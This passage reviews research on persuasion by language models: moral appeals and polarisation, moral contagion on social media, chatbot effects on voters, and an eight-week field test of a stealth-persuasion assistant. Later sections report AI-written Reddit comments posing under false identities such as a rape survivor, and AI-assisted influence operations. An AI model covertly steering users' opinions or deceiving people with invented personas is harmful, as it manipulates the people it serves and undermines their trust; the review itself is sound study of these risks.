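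These findings mostly concern factual arguments, and moral appeals could fare differently. The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote the message. They expect a larger penalty for AI authorship when a message is personal and sounds human. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, which predates today's chatbots, is consistent with this. It argues that people see artificial agents as having no goals of their own, and so pay more attention to how such an agent does things than to why. A moral appeal gives a reason why, so a reader who learns that a machine wrote "we should stop defiling the earth" may wonder who "we" are, but could still accept the machine's figures on petrol prices.

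## Effects on polarisation and moral judgement

A message that raises support for a carbon tax may also change whether readers are still willing to bargain over the tax and how they feel about its opponents. Researchers measure these effects with different questions, although people often call them all polarisation.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy distance | How far apart two sides are on an issue | How strongly do you support or oppose the tax? |
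| Affective polarisation | Dislike and distrust of political opponents | How warmly do you feel toward them, from 0 to 100? |
| Moralisation | Coming to see the issue as a matter of right and wrong | How closely does your view of the tax connect to your core moral beliefs? |

The three can move in different directions. Suppose supporters rate the tax 80 out of 100 on average and opponents rate it 20. A message that calls pollution a desecration raises the opponents' average to 30, so the policy distance falls from 60 points to 50. But the people it won over may think worse of anyone who still opposes the tax.

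### How a moral appeal can harden an attitude

Many researchers have recommended moral reframing as a way to bring political opponents together. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues looked for side effects in three experiments on American adults. Everyone read a neutral description of a technology, either crime surveillance or a hiring algorithm. The control group read nothing else. The other groups also read arguments against the technology and a factual example. The moral messages warned of harm, discrimination or lost freedom, while the non-moral messages called the technology expensive and inefficient.

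Participants then rated their support for the technology and how much their position reflected their moral convictions. In the first two experiments, they had also answered the same questions a week earlier. The table shows the differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Crime surveillance | Hiring algorithm | Hiring algorithm |
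| Participants | 2,151 | 1,590 | 1,015 |
| Increase in opposition, moral message | 0.44 (harm), 0.42 (liberty) | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Increase in opposition, non-moral message | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Change in moral conviction, moral message | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Change in moral conviction, non-moral message | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The two kinds of message were about equally persuasive, so a campaigner who only wanted to change opinions could have used either. But the messages had opposite effects on moral conviction. Only the −0.10 could easily be due to chance.

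The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Participants imagined two candidates for mayor who shared their position, one who refused to make concessions and one who would negotiate. Readers of the moral message supported the uncompromising candidate more than the control group did (by 0.22 standard deviations) and more than readers of the non-moral message (by 0.16). But they weren't significantly less willing to support the candidate who would negotiate.

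In a game with real payoffs, participants chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none. Each faced someone with the opposite view, and they reached a deal only if both picked the same policy. Readers of the moral message conceded less than the control group (by 0.16 standard deviations, p = 0.038). They also conceded less than readers of the non-moral message, but that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors by the published coefficients and could easily be due to chance.

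The evidence that moral messages make people see an issue as moral is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people less willing to compromise. The moral message also made people more certain of their position and made that position more important to them, and either change could explain the smaller concessions. Most participants probably had no settled moral view of hiring algorithms beforehand, so the effect may be smaller on abortion, which many people already see as a moral issue. The experiments also did not test whether the added conviction lasts.

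If it does last, it could make people harder to persuade later. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite research in which people who saw an attitude as moral gave in less to group pressure and changed their minds less in response to arguments. Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that this resistance may suit a persuader whose cause is just, since moral conviction also goes with more political engagement. The same resistance is a drawback for anyone trying to bring two sides together.

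Moral appeals can also directly widen the gap between opposing sides' policy positions if they reach people who already agree with the message. In one pair of experiments, arguments for a position that participants already held strengthened their attitudes when framed in their own side's moral foundations. One experiment found this among conservatives and the other among liberals. The effect on a whole population therefore depends partly on who sees a message.

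### Do moral words help posts spread?

On social media, users help decide who sees a message by sharing it. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appeared in both a moral dictionary and a dictionary of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word predicted about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for the author's number of followers and other factors. The increases multiply, so a tweet with three such words would be predicted to get about 1.73 (1.2³) times as many retweets as a similar tweet with none.

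The result does not apply to moral language in general. Words that were moral but not emotional predicted no additional retweets on gun control or same-sex marriage, and only 4% more per word on climate change. The tone that spread best also varied by topic. Negative moral-emotional words predicted more sharing on climate change but less on same-sex marriage, where most tweets were celebratory.

For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words predicted a larger increase in sharing within the author's own political camp than outside it, but for same-sex marriage the difference was not significant. If the words do cause sharing, they mostly spread posts among people who already agree, and moral appeals to that audience can widen the distance between the two sides.

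In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced these results from the original data and then tested six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two, about COVID-19 and about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They could apply the original study's adjustments only to those two, and the COVID-19 result disappeared when they did.

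They also tested a deliberately absurd theory that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. Each additional X, Y or Z predicted 1% to 13% more sharing in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count on its own predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. Longer tweets contain more of both, but length is probably not the whole explanation, because the letters still tended to predict sharing across analyses with various adjustments, including one for length. With so many tweets, almost any feature can correlate with sharing, so a significant correlation is weak evidence that the feature matters.

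The original team replied with more data, announcing a first meta-analysis in April 2021 (Hendrix, 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*). The published version, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), pools 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations. It estimates a 12% increase in sharing per word (interval 6% to 19%). A new pre-registered replication with 849,266 observations found a 15% increase.

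The reply gives strong evidence that moral-emotional words and sharing go together on average. An average of 12% is compatible with no association on some topics, so it doesn't contradict the failures that Burton and colleagues found. Their main objection also still holds, because more correlational studies can't show that the words cause the sharing. Events that anger people may produce both angry words and many retweets.

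Experiments avoid this problem by varying the wording. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) report that moral-emotional language affects people's stated intentions to share a post. They also found that people saw partisans who shared such posts as more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worthwhile for the other side to talk to.

An ongoing project at Oxford suggests that the estimates also depend on how moral content is measured, although its early results are hard to interpret. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, used GPT-4.1-nano to label moral content in the nine collections from the two earlier papers. Moral content predicted more sharing in seven of them. In the COVID-19 tweets, it predicted 3.35 times as much sharing when the model labelled it, compared with 1.15 times as much when the dictionary method did.

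That comparison probably mixes different quantities. The dictionary figures for COVID-19 and the Mueller report match those Burton and colleagues published for moral-emotional words, but the figures for the three original topics match those of Brady and colleagues for words that are moral but not emotional. A label for a whole tweet would also have a larger effect than one additional word. GPT-4.1-nano was only slightly better than the dictionaries at detecting moral content (F1 of 0.71 against 0.68 and 0.69), too small an improvement to explain a jump from 15% to 235%.

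The association also varies by topic on Chinese social media. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that moral-emotional words spread widely in discussions of individuals' conduct, but that the association was weaker or reversed in discussions of how institutions govern.

Yuan and Chang (2025), in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, looked for similar patterns on TikTok and Instagram during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They collected more than three million posts and used hashtags to identify those about the economy, immigration and either side of the abortion debate. On TikTok the economy had the most posts, but the highest peaks in views came from anti-abortion and immigration content. On Instagram the economy led in both posts and views, and anti-abortion posts had the fewest views.

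Yuan and Chang conclude that TikTok's algorithm helps moralised content go viral. But they compared topics, rather than more and less moral posts on the same topic. The hashtags identified only about 77,000 TikToks and 30,000 Instagram posts, or 4% and 3% of the total, so a few viral videos could produce a peak. Instagram captions also contained more moral language than TikTok captions, which does not fit well with the idea that moral language drove TikTok's peaks. They scored only the captions, and a video's moral appeal may be mostly in its speech and images.

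None of these studies of sharing measured whether readers came to dislike their opponents more. Carriere's *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* describes 2023 experiments that came closer to doing so. People who saw feeds full of outrage scored higher on affective polarisation, but the original paper's title refers to inflated *beliefs* about hostility between groups, so the participants may have been judging how hostile others were rather than feeling more hostile themselves.

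### Respect for opponents after talking with a model

A few researchers have measured how people feel about their opponents after reading a language model's messages or talking with it. In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against participants' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on whether teachers' own social and political views belong in the classroom (1,819) (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). Participants read a generic message, read a personalised one, or had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change their minds.

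Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The exception was the question-led conversation on immigration, which had no clear effect. Personalised messages and conversations were not clearly better than a single generic message.

The researchers also asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect, which they call democratic reciprocity. It rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about teachers. Argyle and colleagues suggest that this was partly because GPT-4 often used tolerance of diversity as an argument on that issue. On immigration, participants moved closer to their opponents' position, but their respect for those opponents did not rise significantly.

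Changing someone's policy view therefore doesn't reliably make that person more tolerant, though in this experiment it didn't clearly make people less tolerant either. By design, GPT-4 always argued against the reader's view, so any successful persuasion brought the two sides closer on policy. The experiment shows little about people who ask a model for arguments they already agree with, and it did not vary the amount of moral language.

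A model can also reduce hostility by describing the other side instead of arguing about policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had chatbots play a typical member of the opposing party in five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. In one, 679 Democrats were randomly assigned to talk with a Republican chatbot about environmental policy for ten minutes, debate cats and dogs with a chatbot, or play a video game. Afterwards, those who had talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17.0 and 17.1 in the other two groups.

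Most of this effect didn't last. In a further experiment with 1,104 Democrats, the lead in warmth fell within a week from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pooling the two experiments gave a lead of 0.12, so a small part of the effect may remain.

The chatbot seems to have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs about opponents' views. Before talking with it, Democrats in another of the experiments thought that the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. The Republican chatbot was more extreme than real Republicans, but closer to their actual views than the Democrats' guesses were. People also warmed more if they found the chatbot informative, but how empathetic they found it was not a significant predictor. On an issue where opponents really are as extreme as people imagine,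 accurate information might do much less.

Evidence from an online forum suggests that language models can push political opponents further apart on policy while reducing hostility. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) compared millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, by enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic, by about enough to move a median comment into the least toxic fifth.

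Wang and colleagues attribute the growing distance to flattery rather than persuasion. Comments that seemed to involve a model tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced agreement within each side more than it softened disagreement between the sides. Less active users, whose comments showed more signs of a model's help, accounted for most of the increase in distance.

Every user gained access to ChatGPT at once, so there was no control group. Wang and colleagues ran tests to rule out the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on the site as explanations. But toxicity also fell in comments that seemed entirely human. Wang and colleagues think this happened because politer norms spread through the forum, though a change in moderation could have had the same effect. Their measure of ideology counts phrases that each party uses in Congress, so longer and more formal writing might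 look more partisan even if the author's views hadn't changed. Polite comments are also not proof that people dislike each other less.

### Changing moral judgements

Some experiments in 2026 went beyond policy opinions and tested whether models can change how people judge right and wrong. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o a deontological outlook, which follows rules such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and another a utilitarian outlook, which aims for the best overall outcome.

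Participants judged 20 dilemmas about causing harm. In ten, the harm brought a large benefit, so the two outlooks conflicted. In the others the benefit was too small to justify the harm, so both outlooks rejected it. Psychologists use the difference between the two sets to calculate separate scores:

outcome score = share of harms rejected when the outlooks agree − share rejected when they conflict

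rule score = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − outcome score)

For example, someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the outlooks agree and six of the ten where they conflict has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a rule score of 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86. If this person rejects four of the second ten instead of six, the scores become 0.5 and 0.80. A few changed answers can therefore change a score substantially.

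In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with a randomly assigned version of the model and judged it again. Those who talked with the rule-following version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, and those who talked with the outcome-focused version scored 0.98 higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas alone again, these gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

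Lyu and colleagues interpret this as people internalising the model's principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their earlier conclusions. Using new dilemmas at the follow-up would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The second experiment partly addresses this problem by asking about different topics. After discussing the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-following model indirectly reduced people's intention to vote for each policy by raising their rule scores. The outcome-focused model had no such indirect effect on any policy. The researchers suggest that people who focus on rules prefer to leave existing policies alone because they want to avoid responsibility for approving something that might be wrong.

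These estimates are less certain than the changes in the scores. The researchers randomised the model, but the estimates also rely on the correlation between participants' rule scores and their policy views. Another factor, such as religion, might lead someone both to score high on rules and to oppose euthanasia.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested shorter conversations with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations the chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four it discussed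 a neutral topic.

| Direction of the chatbot's argument | Participants | Before | Right after | 14 to 16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (neutral topic) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, regression to the mean could explain part of the results. A rating that is unusually high partly by chance will tend to be lower the next time, even without a conversation. Participants' first ratings averaged about 6.1. If two ratings of the same act correlate at 0.8, ratings starting at 7.48 should fall by about 0.3 on their own, and those starting at 3.19 should rise by about 0.6. These shifts would be about half of the immediate changes. They don't show up in the neutral rounds because high and low ratings are averaged together there, so the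 rises and falls largely cancel out.

Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been a simpler safeguard. They also say that the effects grew over two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation. On their overall measure, the difference between moral and neutral rounds at two weeks was barely significant (p = 0.043, after they removed two outliers).

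The conversations had little lasting effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasive chatbot's influence. This doesn't follow, because people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

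People may also adopt a model's moral advice without weighing its reasons. In three experiments published in March 2026, participants revised their judgements of everyday moral dilemmas after receiving advice. They trusted human advisers more, but model advice changed their judgements just as much. A model's record of good or bad advice made no difference. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons could make it less persuasive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that factual claims persuade because people evaluate them. One possible explanation is that everyday dilemmas involve few disputed facts, so people have less use for evidence than they do on questions about taxes or immigration.

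### Have models' moral appeals polarised people?

No experiment described here has shown that moral appeals written by a model polarise the public. The argument that they do combines three findings, each from different texts: models use more moral words than people do, moral messages moralise attitudes, and moral-emotional posts spread further. Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested short messages prepared by researchers, and the tweets Brady and colleagues originally studied date from before chatbots could have written them.

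Carrasco-Farré counted all moral words, including abstract ones such as "dignity", but the association with sharing is mostly limited to moral words that are also emotional. A model could therefore use many more moral words than a person without its posts being shared more.

Direct tests have found little sign that models increase hostility. GPT-4 left respect for opponents unchanged or raised it slightly, and chatbots playing the other party briefly increased warmth toward it. The morally tailored conversations that Crabtree and colleagues tested increased warmth toward transgender people, but the experiment did not measure feelings toward political opponents.

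The experiment by Lyu and colleagues gives better grounds for concern. Two groups that started with nearly identical moral scores ended up most of a standard deviation apart because they had talked with models with different moral outlooks. If companies sold models with opposing outlooks and people chose the ones they agreed with, their judgements could move apart in the same way. If nearly everyone used models with the same outlook, their judgements might converge. Either could happen without a model making political arguments. The experiment did not test whether the two groups would have disliked each other.

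The experiment proposed earlier, which would vary moral appeals while holding the facts constant, could test for polarisation with a few changes. Researchers would need to ask about moral conviction and warmth toward opponents as well as views on the policy, and repeat the questions some weeks later. They would also need to include people who already support the carbon tax, since a moral appeal might harden their views while persuading some opponents.

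## Persuasion outside the survey setting

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read a message or talk with a model. A citizen who receives a campaign's message can delete it, scroll past it or close the chat. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Paid experiments guarantee the first step and measure the second. A campaign's total influence depends on both:

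average change in opinion = share of people reached × share of those who pay attention × effect on those who do

The table applies this to a carbon tax campaign. All the numbers are invented.

| | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share reached | 60% (the video plays) | 1% (they start a chat) |
| Share of those who pay attention | 50% | 60% |
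| Effect on those who do, in points | 1 | 10 |
| Average change across everyone targeted, in points | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The chatbot is ten times as persuasive as the video but moves average opinion only a fifth as much. If the campaign tells the chatbot to use facts instead of moral reframing, and this adds 3 points to its effect, the average change rises from 0.06 to 0.078. If the campaign instead changes the invitation from "Learn about the carbon tax" to "Should polluters pay for their mess?", and this raises the share of people who start a chat from 1% to 2%, the average change doubles to 0.12.

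A moral appeal could therefore have most of its effect before the conversation starts, by getting people to click. The experiments that told a model which appeal to use could not have detected this, since everyone in them had already agreed to take part. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Tweets with moral-emotional words get more retweets on average, but retweeting takes much less effort than a ten-minute conversation about tax.

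### Conversations before three elections

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to each participant's stated political preferences. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

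The table shows how many points, on a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbots moved people who initially opposed the candidate. The figures come from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

| Election | Participants | Shift among opponents, in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | about 2,300 | 3.9 toward Harris, 1.5 toward Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 |

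The effects also reached double digits in another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later, and that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising the candidate's existing supporters.

David Rand, a senior author, says in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that the American effects were smaller because Americans already knew both candidates well and had heard most of the arguments, so new evidence moved them less. Rand proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but the Massachusetts experiment fits it, since most voters there had probably heard little about psychedelics policy.

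Lin and colleagues looked for 27 persuasive strategies in the models' messages. The most common were politeness and evidence, partly because the researchers had asked for both, as Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive*. Their frequency therefore doesn't show which strategies a model would use without being asked. A more informative result is that the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. This comes close to separating the effect of facts from that of moral appeals, but a model that has to avoid facts may also write vaguer or shorter messages.

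Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe the most persuasive conversations as calm and full of evidence, but also acknowledging people's concerns and connecting arguments to broadly shared values. Personal stories and attempts to stir anger worked less well. The models chose when to use each strategy, so the comparison can't show whether appeals to shared values made the conversations more persuasive than evidence alone would have.

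The shift toward Harris was about four times the average effect of video advertisements that other researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen and colleagues caution that such comparisons are indirect, because the participants and settings differed. The comparisons also leave out the cost of getting a voter to talk with a chatbot.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Joshua Kalla, who helped run the field experiment with abortion-rights canvassers, and several co-authors estimated this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They had found that, a month later, a chatbot and a three-minute video had each raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points. They then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk with a chatbot and divided the cost per conversation by 0.05.

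| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, they estimated that YouTube advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter. They assumed a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view, and that only 1% of the 5-point effect would remain outside a survey, since viewers at home don't watch as carefully as paid participants. That leaves an effect of 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, which cost $100.

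The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of the advertisements' effect would survive. Kalla and co-authors asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much would survive, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the advertisements to about $7 per voter. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. They acknowledge both choices, and that people on Prolific engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. The estimates therefore don't establish that chatbots are cheaper, although later writers often cite them as evidence that they are.

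The figures on reach need fewer assumptions. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Kalla and co-authors suspect that this is an upper limit, because people are more willing to respond to a university than to a campaign. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

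Newer chatbots would do better. The four that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 immediately raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 points, compared with about 13 for the chatbot in the earlier work. If the extra effect lasts equally well, the cost per voter falls by about a third, but a more persuasive model does not make anyone more likely to click on the advertisement.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

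A company that already runs a popular chatbot does not need to pay to reach people. It could quietly change the instructions its model receives before every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but they might miss a subtler change.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such a change could achieve. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, in which trust in the assistant rose slightly, the researchers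 randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- Stealth (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the assistant argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally.
- Control (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instruction.
- Single conversation (632 people): the assistant had no such instruction, but in the final survey a chatbot openly argued against the person's view of universal basic income.

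Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. In the hidden instruction, they told the assistant to watch for openings in such conversations, explain the idea and add one or two sentences for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose. The researchers paid each participant 4 dollars for every week with at least ten conversations, whatever the topic.

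The table shows effects in the direction the assistant or chatbot argued. The second row converts the published results from a five-point scale to a 0–100 scale.

| | Stealth, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on three questions combined, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a scale from 0 to 100 | about 1 point | about 12 points |
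| Change in the share of people on the argued side of a $1,500 monthly payment (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The contrast between 1 point and 21 comes from the last row, which counts people who switch sides. The 12 points in the row above are easier to compare with other experiments, and are close to the 13 points by which models moved opinion in the contests with expert persuaders. The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the combined questions, and indistinguishable from it on the single question about $1,500. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the stealth effect grew over time.

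### Why the open conversation did so much more

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up universal basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the argument.

But missed exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues divided the effect by that share to estimate the effect on people whom the argument actually reached:

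0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The open conversation's effect was still about five times as large. More mentions did not help either. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions did not change more.

The arguments were much weaker in the stealth conversations. Sentences naming universal basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. An aside in a chat about household budgets has little room for evidence, and the person may not reply to it. This fits the finding that persuasion rises with the number of factual claims, although the experiment did not vary the claims or the moral appeals.

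An assistant told to be subtle can still shift opinions when the conversation is already about the topic. During the warm-up weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had a similar instruction to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes afterwards, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last seen the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o's effects shrank by more than half within a month.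 If the open conversation's effect faded equally fast, it would be about 0.14 after a month, which is still well above the stealth effect but no longer ten times as large. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure this in a second survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

Participants in the stealth group found the assistant slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations). They did not clearly use it less during the experiment, perhaps because the payments gave them a reason to stay.

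### What the field experiment leaves open

Some features of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, paid people to keep chatting and added prompts about the economy. Other features made it harder. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information. Outside a study, a company could also train its model to persuade, slant the sources its search tool returns, or push a general political outlook instead of a single policy.

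The experiment provides little evidence about issues on which people hold strong moral convictions, and these issues rarely come up in conversations on the platform. Abortion was the subject of 0.04% of conversations and immigration of 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. An assistant that made moral appeals about abortion only when the subject came up naturally would almost never make one.

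Neither the stealth group nor the single-conversation group shows how many people would choose to have an openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. That seems right for people who never discuss politics with a chatbot, but it is less clear for people who choose to.

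### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView post their opinions and ask others to argue against them. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested language models there on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Accounts posing as ordinary users posted more than 1,700 comments written by models. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their past posts.

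In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the models' comments earned deltas, the forum's award for changing someone's mind, at three to six times the usual human rate. This suggests that models can be highly persuasive when people volunteer to hear the other side. The comparison with humans was weak, however, because an ordinary forum comment may be a quick remark by someone who isn't trying hard to persuade.

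The accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Such a claim gives readers a reason to trust the speaker, and it is often a moral appeal as well, since it appeals to readers' compassion or respect. The design makes it impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the false identities, and the deltas do not show which moral foundations the comments invoked.

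The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The forum's rules require people to disclose AI-written comments. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers decided not to publish the paper, and the university said it would review such projects more strictly.

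Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not name the subject. This probably made them a little more suspicious than ordinary users would be, but everyone had consented.

### Propaganda sites and influence operations

Covert campaigns also involve persuasion outside surveys, though their effects are harder to measure. In a 2025 paper, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a website in a Russian-backed campaign that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles, which made its propaganda cheaper to produce. The researchers found that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive and credible as the older ones. The researchers did not analyze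 the articles' moral language.

AI companies see a different part of these campaigns, because the operators draft plans and texts on the companies' systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

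A French advertising company used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them through more than 250 fake commenting accounts. It took whichever political side its clients seemed to want, sometimes rewriting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Few real people responded, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. A platform aimed at Malaysian elections had about a thousand fake accounts and used census data to target tensions over race, religion and royalty. It also reached only Category Two.

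The operations that reached real audiences already had an outlet. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group. The station broadcast the material daily and local news sites repeated it, which made the operation Category Four. Across the nine cases, Anthropic found that operations had the widest reach when state media distributed their content.

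OpenAI's recent reports fit the same pattern. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, that apparently reached small audiences. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

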